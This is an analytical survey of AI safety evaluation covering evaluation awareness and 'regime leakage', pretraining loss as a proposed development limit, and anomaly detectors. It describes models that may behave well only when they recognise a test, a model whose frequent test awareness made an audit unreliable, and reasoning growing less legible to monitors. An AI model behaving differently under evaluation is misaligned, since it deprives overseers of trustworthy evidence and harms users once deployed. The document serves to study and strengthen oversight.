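The trial also shows how far a benchmark score can be from the outcome it stands for. The benchmark presents a well-described problem and scores an answer, whereas a novice has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it properly, recognise good advice and carry it out by hand. The novices may have been limited by how they used the models rather than by the models' knowledge, in which case better interfaces or more practised users could change the result without any improvement on the benchmark. The trial compared access with no access, so its result is specific to those models and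 those users. More capable models have since replaced them, and a trial that takes months is likely to describe an earlier generation.

### Regime leakage

Every comparison so far assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as it would elsewhere. With evaluation awareness, the test itself can cause a regime shift. Santos-Grueiro calls the cues that make this possible *regime leakage*. His argument runs as follows:

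1. A model is either in a test or in real use, and nobody tells it which.
2. Tests and real use differ in wording, formatting, available tools and the way a conversation develops. The interaction therefore carries information about which of the two it is.
3. A capable model can use this information to estimate the probability that it is in a test.
4. It can then follow one policy when that probability is high and another when it is low.
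5. Evaluators see only the behaviour in tests, so they cannot tell this model from one that always behaves well.

More testing does not solve the problem unless the new tests remove the cues that distinguish them from real use. It may make the problem worse if the developer trains away every failure found, because this training rewards a model that behaves well only in tests as much as one that behaves well everywhere.

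How different the two policies can be depends on how much information leaks. Let I be the information that the whole interaction carries about whether it is a test, in natural units, and let B be the greatest possible harm from one action. If tests and real use are equally common, Santos-Grueiro's bound is

difference in average harm ≤ B × √(2I)

The derivation combines three facts. Average harm can differ by at most B times the *total variation*, the largest difference in the probability of any set of actions. The total variation is at most the square root of twice the information that the actions carry about the setting. The actions can't carry more information about the setting than the interaction they respond to does.

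If a single cue lets a model guess correctly 60% of the time, I is about 0.02 and harm can differ by at most 20% of B. At 90% accuracy, the limit is 86% of B. Weak cues can add up. A model that follows the majority of 25 independent cues, each right 60% of the time, will be right about 85% of the time. Long agentic tasks can contain many more such cues than a single question.

The bound also assumes that the same action does equal harm in testing and in use. Instructions for an attack harm nobody if only an evaluator reads them, so a model that gave the same instructions in both settings would do much more harm in use, even though its behaviour had not changed. The bound is best read as a limit on how far *behaviour* can differ, and the evaluator still has to judge what that behaviour would do outside the test.

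Santos-Grueiro also tried to remove information about the setting from inside language models. A small classifier predicted the setting from a model's last layer, and training penalised the model when the prediction was correct. One 7-billion-parameter model had learned to agree with a false claim when the user seemed to believe that the Earth is flat. The classifier's accuracy fell to chance when the penalty was about halfway through its range, but the model kept agreeing with the false claim until the penalty was near its maximum. A probe's failure to detect evaluation awareness is therefore weak evidence that a model can't act on it.

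### Whether models recognise tests, and what they do about it

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 37 open models from seven families, with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, to classify chat transcripts as tests or real use. Of these, 24 did better than chance. The best had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. Training models to follow instructions improved this ability more than making them larger did.

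Part of the apparent awareness was only sensitivity to format. Some test questions look like exam papers, so a model can recognise their layout without detecting their purpose. On a dataset that varied layout and purpose separately, the best AUROC fell to 0.622, and one model's score dropped from 0.676 to 0.508.

The researchers then compared several measures of awareness, including how well models recognised tests and how much the framing of a request changed their behaviour. Only one of 15 correlations between measures was significant. Models that recognised tests better were less resistant to changes of framing, with a correlation of −0.79. With 37 models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.32 to be significant even before correcting for multiple comparisons, so the measures in the other 14 pairs may still be related. But given these results, an evaluator can't assume that one awareness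 score would agree with the others. The models were small, and frontier models may be more consistent.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared what models represent internally with what they write. In six open models, a probe separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test prompts contained no sign of awareness of being tested. The correlation between the probe's score and the awareness voiced in the answer was below 0.19.

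That correlation understates how closely the internal pattern is related to the awareness models voice. When only about 5% of answers show any awareness, even a perfect relation would give a correlation of about 0.39 if each answer is counted separately. But for four of the six models, the peak correlation was no higher than for a random direction in the activations. Pushing the activations towards the test side did make models voice more awareness, so the internal pattern can influence what they write even if it does not predict it well. Evaluators therefore can't conclude that a model has not recognised a test just because its reasoning doesn't mention one.

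Heidari and colleagues, citing a 2026 Anthropic document, report that an outside evaluator declined to assess whether a frontier model was misaligned because the model voiced awareness of being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own tests unreliable.

A calculation shows when this is the right decision. Suppose a model voices awareness of being tested in a share a of test runs and always behaves well in those runs, but does harm at rate h in the rest. The evaluator measures a harm rate of (1 − a) × h. If a is 6%, h is only 1.06 times the measured rate, a small error compared with others in such tests. If a is 80%, h is five times the measured rate. If the evaluator sees no harm, only the runs without awareness count as evidence.

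### When awareness makes little difference

The calculation assumes the worst case, in which awareness always prevents harm, but in practice awareness may have little effect. Nayan and colleagues tested one 8-billion-parameter model on 2,587 pairs of requests, identical except that one was framed as real and the other as hypothetical. The hypothetical framing more than doubled the share of reasoning that mentioned an evaluation, from 1.7% to 3.9%. Outright refusals fell from 16.5% to 10.7%, but full compliance rose only from 11.2% to 11.4%, because most of the lost refusals became ambiguous answers. This is limited evidence about voiced awareness itself, since an increase of about two percentage points could not have changed the overall results much.

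The same researchers also tested 35 models on harmful requests with four added framings. Compliance changed significantly in only 21 of the 140 combinations of model and framing. On average, models complied with 18.0% of the original requests, 13.2% when the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the answer, and 12.2% when it called the situation real. If the models had been hiding bad behaviour from evaluators, they should have complied more when the prompt described the situation as real, but they complied slightly less. Both framings may have made them more careful.

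The average effect across small open models was weak, but some models responded strongly. One complied 30 points more often under a hypothetical framing, and mentioning a grader or a real situation cut compliance by up to 44 points in some others. A developer who needs to know how its own model responds can therefore learn little from the average.

### Awareness in tests and in real traffic

A high rate of voiced awareness in tests is hard to interpret on its own, because a model may also mention being tested when it talks to ordinary users. Developers can compare the two rates. Let t be the share of test runs in which a model voices awareness and u the share of real conversations. If its harm rate is h₁ when it voices awareness and h₀ when it does not, then

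harm in use − harm in tests = (t − u) × (h₀ − h₁)

Suppose h₀ is 10% and h₁ is zero. With t at 30% and u at 28%, the harm rate is 7.0% in tests and 7.2% in real use, so the test is nearly right despite the awareness. With u at 1%, the harm rate in real use is 9.9%, and the test misses almost a third of it. The difference between t and u matters more than either rate alone. If awareness does not affect behaviour, h₀ − h₁ is zero and awareness does not distort the test result.

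A fair comparison needs similar requests in the tests and in real traffic. If the tests are dangerous requests and the real traffic is mostly recipes and homework, the two rates could differ because of the subject rather than because the tests are artificial. Developers can reduce this problem by replaying real conversations with the new model, with suitable privacy protections. A replay contains few of the cues found in a written test. But dangerous requests are rare in ordinary traffic, and replaying an agent's work requires simulating the files and websites the original agent used, which can introduce new cues.

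The comparison also covers only awareness that the model puts into words. If a model recognises tests without saying so, t and u could both be zero while its behaviour still differs. Developers could repeat the comparison using a probe's scores instead, but they would first have to show that the probe responds to a prompt's purpose rather than its layout.

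## Scaling-law forecasts and pretraining loss as a safety limit

Developers can't evaluate capabilities until there is a model to test, so they use scaling laws to estimate what a training run will produce before they pay for it. These laws extrapolate from smaller runs to larger ones, and they predict pretraining loss well. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed using loss to set shared limits on AI development, which makes sense only if loss also tracks what models can do.

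### Forecasting the loss

The standard scaling law is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss on text that the model did not see in training, N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because text cannot be predicted perfectly. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by the finite data. A and B set the size of these two terms, and α and β determine how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

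Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For a model with 10 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens, this gives

L = 1.69 + 0.16 + 0.28 = 2.13

Ten times as many parameters multiply the second term by 10^(−0.34), or 0.46, and ten times as much data multiplies the third by 0.52. The forecast for 100 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens is therefore

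L = 1.69 + 0.07 + 0.15 = 1.91

Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so the second run needs 100 times as much compute as the first. It is also well outside the range of the experiments, whose largest models had about 16 billion parameters.

In *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt* (2024), Besiroglu and colleagues recovered much of the original data from a published chart and fitted the same formula again. They got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. Before rounding, the two sets of constants give these forecasts:

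| Parameters | Tokens | Loss, original constants | Loss, refitted constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.58 | 2.53 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.91 | 1.96 |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.80 | 1.88 |

The forecasts in the last row differ by 0.08, mostly because the estimates of E differ. That is a small error for planning a budget, but it is as large as the improvement that the refitted curve predicts from the last hundredfold increase in computing. The constants also depend on the text, how the developer splits it into tokens, and the training method. A better method can reach a lower loss with the same N and D, and a curve fitted to the old method will then overestimate the loss.

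### Why the curve might hold

Nobody has a complete explanation of why loss follows such a curve, but several simple theories produce one. Hutter's *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) imagines a world of separate facts, in which the kth most common fact turns up with a probability proportional to 1/k^(1+a). A learner makes errors only on facts it has not met. After n examples it has probably met every fact with a probability above 1/n, which means roughly the first K = n^(1/(1+a)) of them. The remaining errors come from the rarer facts:

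Σ 1/k^(1+a) over all k > K ∝ K^(−a) = n^(−a/(1+a))

If a is 0.39, the exponent is 0.28, which is the β that Hoffmann and colleagues found. On this theory the curve is smooth because it averages over a huge number of small discoveries, and it would bend if new training text had a different mix of common and rare facts.

Other theories derive the exponent from the number of dimensions along which the data vary. These theories also lead to a power law, so a good fit does not show which theory is right. None of them identifies the facts a model needs for a dangerous task, so even a correct theory of loss would not explain the link between loss and danger.

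### From loss to ability

Raschka (2026) points out in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that loss does not measure success at tasks, but he finds it fascinating how well loss still correlates with the performance people perceive.

Two models can have the same loss on the right answer to a multiple-choice question and still choose different answers. Suppose both give the right answer a probability of 30%, for a loss of −ln 0.3, or about 1.2. If the first model gives no wrong answer more than 25%, it picks the right one, but if the second gives one wrong answer 40%, it picks that instead. Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, conclude that forecasting test scores requires predicting how probability moves among particular wrong answers as well as onto the right one. This is one reason scores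 are harder to forecast than loss.

A model with lower loss can be less accurate. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that a new, more confident model has lower perplexity than the old one only if its accuracy has risen enough to match. For example, a model that answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly but is always 99.9% confident has an average loss of 0.69. A model that answers 80% correctly and is always 80% confident has a loss of 0.50, so choosing by loss would select the less accurate model.

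Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined how often forecasts of ability work. They took 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues and checked whether performance, y, followed a simple function of the loss on held-out text, x:

y = a × exp(c × x) + b

Only 18 tasks, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably in this way. On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too noisily, or showed no trend. Sudden jumps are an especially difficult problem for safety because tests on small models don't reveal an ability that a slightly larger model will have.

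Small changes in the set-up also altered the results. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, models trained on two different collections of web text followed the same curve when Lourie and colleagues measured loss on web text. When they measured it on programming code instead, one collection appeared much better. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the same switch reversed which collection looked better. They also compared ten tasks that appeared in two studies, and three showed different trends. Performance on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one study, which used fewer answer choices, but followed a clean curve in the other. BoolQ seemed to have no trend in one study because that study's models covered too narrow a range of losses.

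The models from the second study had at most a billion parameters, and Lourie and colleagues accept that better methods may make such forecasts more reliable. They also cite several teams that found that models with the same pretraining loss tend to perform equally well, whatever their size and amount of training data. This resembles Prentice's second criterion for a surrogate endpoint, that once the surrogate is known, the treatment makes no further difference. If the pattern held for every training method, loss would be an excellent measure of ability. But the teams compared models that differed in pretraining, and the pattern may not hold for other kinds of training, just as a surrogate that works for one class of treatment may fail for another.

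### Why OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a limit on loss

The first widely used limits were based on the amount of compute used in a training run. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, observed that governments were writing laws on the assumption that more capable AI would come from larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to other methods. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* describes training compute as an increasingly unreliable measure, partly because developers now use one model's outputs to train another and rely more on training after pretraining.

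Laws in California and New York set the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ operations. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 had used less, including some that advanced the frontier. Better algorithms had reduced the computing needed for a given result. Loss reflects this progress because it measures the result of pretraining rather than the computing used.

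Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made the case for loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argues that the intelligence developers harness comes mostly from training a model to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large body of text. Progress at prediction should therefore underlie progress in many abilities at once. 机器之心 also lists practical advantages of loss: it saturates more slowly than ordinary benchmarks, it might warn of abilities nobody has thought to test, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

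Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code. GPT-4o had a loss of 0.904 (perplexity 2.47). GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, had a loss of 0.761 (perplexity 2.14), and an unreleased model had reached 0.732. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70. He does not know what they will be, and he also expects models to become better at recognising tests and harder to audit. He proposes that developers agree not to cross certain limits, based on loss and other measurements, until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One such milestone would be a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes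 out before answering.

Forecasts of when developers will reach that range depend on which part of the record is extrapolated. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, with a break in February 2026. Loss fell by 0.022 per year before the break and by 0.156 per year after it. Getting from 0.761 to 0.70 would take OpenAI almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. A single line fitted in January 2026 would have given no reason to expect the faster rate.

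*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero et al., 2023) describes such breaks with curves made of several smoothly joined pieces. These curves fit past changes of direction better than a single power law does. But many different curves fit the existing measurements equally well and diverge beyond them, so a forecaster still needs some evidence of where the next break will come.

Pachocki named four weaknesses of his proposal, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, summarise:

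- Losses are hard to compare between companies.
- They do not correspond directly to evaluations that people can act on.
- They leave out advances made after pretraining.
- Nobody knows the lowest loss that a model could reach.

Companies' losses are hard to compare partly because companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two equally good models predict the same passage with a total loss of 1,170. If one company splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69, and only the second would appear to have crossed a limit of 0.70. Davidmanheim raised this problem because Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove this difference, and OpenAI staff replied that this would not be hard. Companies would also have to test their models on the same text, and Lourie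 and colleagues' results show that the choice of text matters.

Connecting a level of loss with a particular danger is harder. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI's chart shows how the two were related in the past, but not what a model will be able to do at 0.69. Pachocki's answer is to be cautious because nobody knows. This is a sensible reason to slow down, but it doesn't support choosing 0.70 over 0.72.

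### Equal loss, unequal ability

Twelve days later, Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and the lead author of a famous 2020 paper on scaling laws. He published the losses of Anthropic's models and called loss an excellent research tool, but found three drawbacks to using it as a limit. The most basic is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning.

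To compare models, Kaplan used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. The research organisation Epoch AI maintains the original. In simplified form, the index assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp[−s(C − d)])

where C is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty and s determines how sharply scores rise with capability. Analysts estimate all three from a large table of results, so that they can compare models that took different tests. Epoch AI's scale gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

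The losses and the Anthropic scores in this table are those that 机器之心 reports from Kaplan's charts:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 129 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 143 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 138 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 142 |

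Each company measured loss on its own code, so the Claude losses cannot be compared with OpenAI's. The two indices agree closely, so Anthropic's choice of benchmarks probably did not produce the pattern. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was much more capable.

This is a regime shift like the one in the earlier worked example, where a new training method increased danger without changing the metric. Suppose an analyst had fitted a straight line to the losses and scores of GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, neither of which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. Between those two models, loss fell by 0.028 and the score rose by 10 points, or about 3.6 points for every 0.01. On that line, o3 should have scored just under 128. It scored 149, which would have required a loss of about 0.84. Two models are too few to establish a rule, but GPT-4o and o1 have the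 same loss and their scores differ by 15.5 points, which no straight line based on loss can explain.

There is a partial explanation for why pretraining loss can stop predicting a model's capabilities. Raschka describes pretraining as giving a model knowledge, and later training as letting it use that knowledge. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to check its work or break a problem into steps, but OpenAI takes its loss figures from the base model, before that training. This explanation does not predict how many points a given amount of reinforcement learning will add to a benchmark score. But it does give a reason to distrust the earlier relation between loss and capability once reinforcement learning is added, and developers know when they are adding it.

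People could not have foreseen the shift from loss, but they could see it in the finished models' benchmark scores, which rose steadily while loss barely changed. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's pretraining loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Over the same period, OpenAI's models gained 27 points on Epoch AI's index. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 also had similar losses but were 21 points apart on the index.

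Loss may still work within a narrower regime. 机器之心 reports losses and scores for seven Claude models from 2026, four released and three internal. The losses run from 0.250 down to 0.225 and the scores from 169.9 up to 186.3, with a correlation of −0.95. Fisher's method gives a range of 0.68 to 0.99 for the strength of that correlation, but this range is too narrow because the models are closely related. Anthropic was also improving the later stages of training during these months, which could account for part of the pattern.

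The relationship between loss and capability also changed. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Fable 5, the index rose by about 10 points for every 0.01 drop in loss. Among the seven models from 2026, it rose by only 5.6 points. The earlier rate would have predicted a gain of about 25 points over Fable 5 for the strongest internal model, but it gained 16. According to 机器之心, METR also found that OpenAI's loss began falling 4 to 10 times faster in 2026 without a comparable acceleration in the capability index. Although loss had previously failed to reflect large gains in capability, a forecast based on it would now have overstated the speed-up.

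Part of that acceleration might not be real. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart may not correct for this. He also notes that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artifact in the shape of the curve, and that OpenAI admits its sample of code is small. Mowshowitz doubts that an artifact explains the acceleration. Publishing the same models' losses on several other texts would help settle the question.

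### How a limit could change what developers do

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily manipulate loss, which makes it vulnerable to Goodhart's law. 机器之心 lists several of his examples. A developer could change how training slows down at the end, add other objectives to next-token prediction, or let the format of the test text drift from that of the training text. Each could make the reported loss worse without weakening the final model.

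Larsen and colleagues offer an extreme case, a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite on any text containing that letter, because −ln 0 is infinite. A subtler version would be enough to evade a limit. Suppose a developer trains its model to give a probability of one in a billion to a harmless kind of token that makes up one token in 200. These tokens alone add

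(1/200) × −ln(10⁻⁹) ≈ 0.10

to the average loss. That would hide more than two thirds of OpenAI's progress from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra.

Such a trick would barely hurt a developer's sales, because customers do not pay for a low pretraining loss. To get a low score on a capability index instead, the developer would have to sell a worse product or misreport the results. Kaplan thinks auditors would be more likely to catch the misreporting. An auditor could inspect the training code and data for tricks that manipulate the loss, or briefly retrain the model to recover its predictions. But Larsen and colleagues point out that it may be unclear what counts as cheating. A company might have a good reason to train a model to predict several tokens at once, and this could worsen the model's ordinary loss.

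Davidmanheim thinks that loss is harder to manipulate than most plausible alternatives, although he agrees that a developer could deliberately spoil it on a known text. He seems right about accidental distortion, because loss averages over so many tokens that a developer is unlikely to change it much without trying. But anyone arguing for a binding limit also has to account for developers who distort loss deliberately.

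A limit could also change companies' behaviour even if none of them cheat. If companies are not allowed to improve pretraining, they have a stronger incentive to apply more reinforcement learning to smaller and cheaper base models. Kaplan considers this the more dangerous route. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a mistake in the reward for even one of them can teach a model to pursue high scores in ways its developers did not intend.

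As evidence, Kaplan compared four models that went through the same later training. An automated audit rated their misaligned behaviour, with lower scores being better:

| Model | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The models with stronger pretraining behaved better. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most evaluation awareness and may have behaved well because it recognised the audit. The comparison also varied the pretraining and kept the later training the same. To test whether a limit on loss would make models more dangerous, Anthropic would need to increase the reinforcement learning on a single base model and measure how the behaviour changes.

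However, OpenAI found that models with lower losses can do more tasks without a written chain of thought, which leaves less for monitors to read. It also reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become somewhat less legible. Kaplan acknowledges the problem but expects better pretraining to also produce better monitors. Neither company has published a measurement comparing these two risks.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add other measures, including a capability index for finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants independent evaluators to work inside companies, and developers to wait some days before using a new model in their own research. A capability index would have detected the jump from GPT-4o to o1. But developers can measure it only after reinforcement learning, when the model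 already exists. Loss is available earlier, while they can still decide how to continue.

### The case for adopting the limit anyway

Larsen, Lifland and Westover of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, accept most of these objections but still favour a limit. They analyse a simple version, in which companies agree not to train models with a lower loss for at least the next few months. They think this would be better than nothing, though not as good as other ways of slowing AI development.

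They respond to the objection about reinforcement learning by saying that it makes the limit incomplete rather than harmful. Slowing one route to greater capability can gain time even if another remains open. How much time is uncertain, because they think it plausible that today's base models are already good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through later training alone. Such systems could build stronger AI despite a limit on pretraining loss.

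The argument depends on how people use the limit. If a company must stop when a model's loss falls below the limit, the rule can be useful even though some dangerous models stay above it. If a company or a regulator takes a loss above the limit as evidence that a model is safe, they are using it to rule out danger, and o3 shows how that inference can fail. Larsen and colleagues recognise that a limit on loss might crowd out better rules, but they expect the opposite, because people could extend a first agreement.

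A more serious difficulty is what they call *overhang*. While the limit is in force, researchers can keep finding better training methods without using them in a large run. Suppose OpenAI stopped at 0.76 for six months while its methods improved at a rate that would lower loss by 0.156 a year. When the limit ended, its next model could have a loss almost 0.08 lower, which is more than the 0.06 between 0.76 and 0.70. Someone might also steal the new methods in the meantime and use them without observing any limit.

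Larsen and colleagues reply that a delay does harm overall only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained, and that governments or companies could lift the limit gradually. They would support the proposal much more strongly if it also restricted research on pretraining methods. They expect that others would notice blatant cheating and amend the rule. This reply is weaker for subtle cheating, which could benefit a company a good deal before anyone changed the rule.

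People who already think developers should slow down can argue for a limit on pretraining loss without knowing precisely how loss relates to danger. Someone who wants to stop only when a model becomes dangerous needs to know what loss corresponds to that point, and no one knows. Loss can therefore be a good enough metric for a general slowdown but a poor guide to which models require a slowdown.

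### When the trend itself changes speed

A capability index reflects gains from reinforcement learning, but a forecast based on its past growth can still be wrong if the growth rate changes. Epoch AI fitted one line to the best models trained to reason at length before answering and another to the best models without that training. The non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year, while the reasoning models, starting with OpenAI's o1 series in September 2024, gained 14.

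The older trend would soon have misled forecasters. The first reasoning model on Epoch AI's line, o1-mini, scored 136.6, which was within the 90% prediction interval for non-reasoning models. Three months later, o1 scored 142.7, above both the 134 implied by the older trend and the interval's upper limit of 139. The older trend implied a best score of about 144 by June 2026, but Claude Fable 5 had scored 162.5 by then. Epoch AI calculated the interval using models released up to February 2025, so a forecaster in 2024 would have had less data.

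In an earlier analysis that did not separate the two kinds of model, Epoch AI also looked for a change of speed by fitting two connected lines to 17 record-setting scores from December 2021 to December 2025. The best fit rose by 8.3 points a year until April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards. Epoch AI estimated, with 90% confidence, that progress had sped up by a factor of between 1.3 and 3.1.

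Reasoning models could still be the main cause of the acceleration, even though the interval for the date of the change, March 2023 to August 2024, ended just before the first of them appeared. Epoch AI required the two fitted lines to meet, so if scores rose suddenly in late 2024, the lines could meet earlier than the real change. The trend alone cannot identify the cause, which a forecaster needs to know to judge whether the acceleration will last.

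In 2026 METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic looking for causes. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing and the use of AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. Anthropic's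 benchmarks were also close to saturation.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the total rate was 1.9 times the old one, progress without that assistance would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. Unlike a one-off improvement in training, AI assistance may accelerate growth again if better models speed up the research that produces the next ones. A straight line fitted to the past year would then be too low. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

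The estimate matters for a safety decision because a doubling of the speed of progress is part of Anthropic's threshold for automated research, and the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values below and above two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also saw evidence on algorithmic progress and research bottlenecks that might have helped outsiders judge whether the acceleration would continue, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

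## Anomaly detectors and probes

Forecasts and capability evaluations help a company decide what to train and release. Once a model is running, the company has to make a new decision about each request: whether to let the model answer, block it or call in a person. An anomaly detector gives each input x, or the model's internal state while processing it, a score s(x) that is higher for less normal cases. It raises an alarm when

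s(x) > τ

Choosing the threshold τ is a safety decision, because a lower threshold catches more harm but also produces more false alarms. A detector's AUROC summarises how well it ranks cases across all thresholds, so it does not show how many harmful cases the detector will miss or how many harmless ones it will flag at the threshold in use.

### The conformal rule

A score of 7.3 means nothing until someone knows what scores normal inputs get. The *conformal* method finds out by scoring n normal inputs that played no part in training the detector. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, analyse the resulting rule. If high scores are suspicious, it is

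p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as s(x)) / (n + 1)

The detector raises an alarm when p(x) is at most α, the false-alarm rate the company will accept. With 999 calibration scores and α at 1%, it raises an alarm when at most nine of them are at least as high as the new score.

If the new input is also normal and comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,000 scores, so it lands in the top ten 1% of the time. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) stresses that this holds for samples of any size, whatever detector produced the scores. The 1% rate can therefore be trusted without knowing how the detector works, as long as conditions stay the same.

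But the rule doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch harmful inputs, because its derivation includes no assumptions about how they score. If s(x) were a random number, the false alarm rate would still be 1%, and the detector would catch 1% of harmful inputs.

The limit on false alarms also holds only on average over the calibration samples a company might have drawn. With 999 calibration scores, the true rate for a particular company will usually be between 0.5% and 1.7%. Bates and colleagues offer a stricter version that keeps the rate within the limit for a chosen share of users, such as 95%, but it can miss more outliers. They also warn against combining results as if they were independent, because all the alarms depend on the same calibration scores. If an analyst uses a standard method to combine results for three times as many new inputs as calibration scores, a test with a nominal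 false-alarm rate of 5% has an actual rate of about 20%.

The limit α on the false alarm rate can fail when conditions change. If users start sending a new kind of harmless request that scores high, the rate will exceed α, and reviewers will notice the extra work. But reviewers will see nothing unusual if the new requests are harmful and score low.

### Limits on detecting the unfamiliar

*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proved that no score can detect every kind of change from a detector's normal data. Suppose a service receives 1,000 different requests, all equally common, and its detector scores each request by how rare it is. All 1,000 then have the same score. If next month's users send only one of these requests, and it is dangerous, the scores will not change.

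The general proof uses the same idea. A score reduces a complicated input to one number, so different inputs can have the same score, and the inputs can change in some ways without changing the distribution of scores. When that happens, the detector flags the new inputs exactly as often as normal ones, which is no better than chance, even if it knows the normal distribution perfectly. The result applies to detectors that judge one input at a time, but someone who read the whole month's requests together would notice the repetition.

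Detectors also fail on changes that look easy to detect. Image models trained on pictures of animals and vehicles assigned higher probabilities to photographs of house numbers than to pictures like those they were trained on. A detector that flagged improbable images therefore did worse than chance. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to errors in the models' probability estimates.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, asked when an algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from normal examples alone. If unfamiliar inputs can overlap with normal ones, no algorithm succeeds in every case. Even if the two never overlap, standard neural networks can learn the task in general only when the number of possible inputs is finite. Detection is possible under narrower conditions, such as when unfamiliar images clearly differ from normal ones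 in subject and style. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

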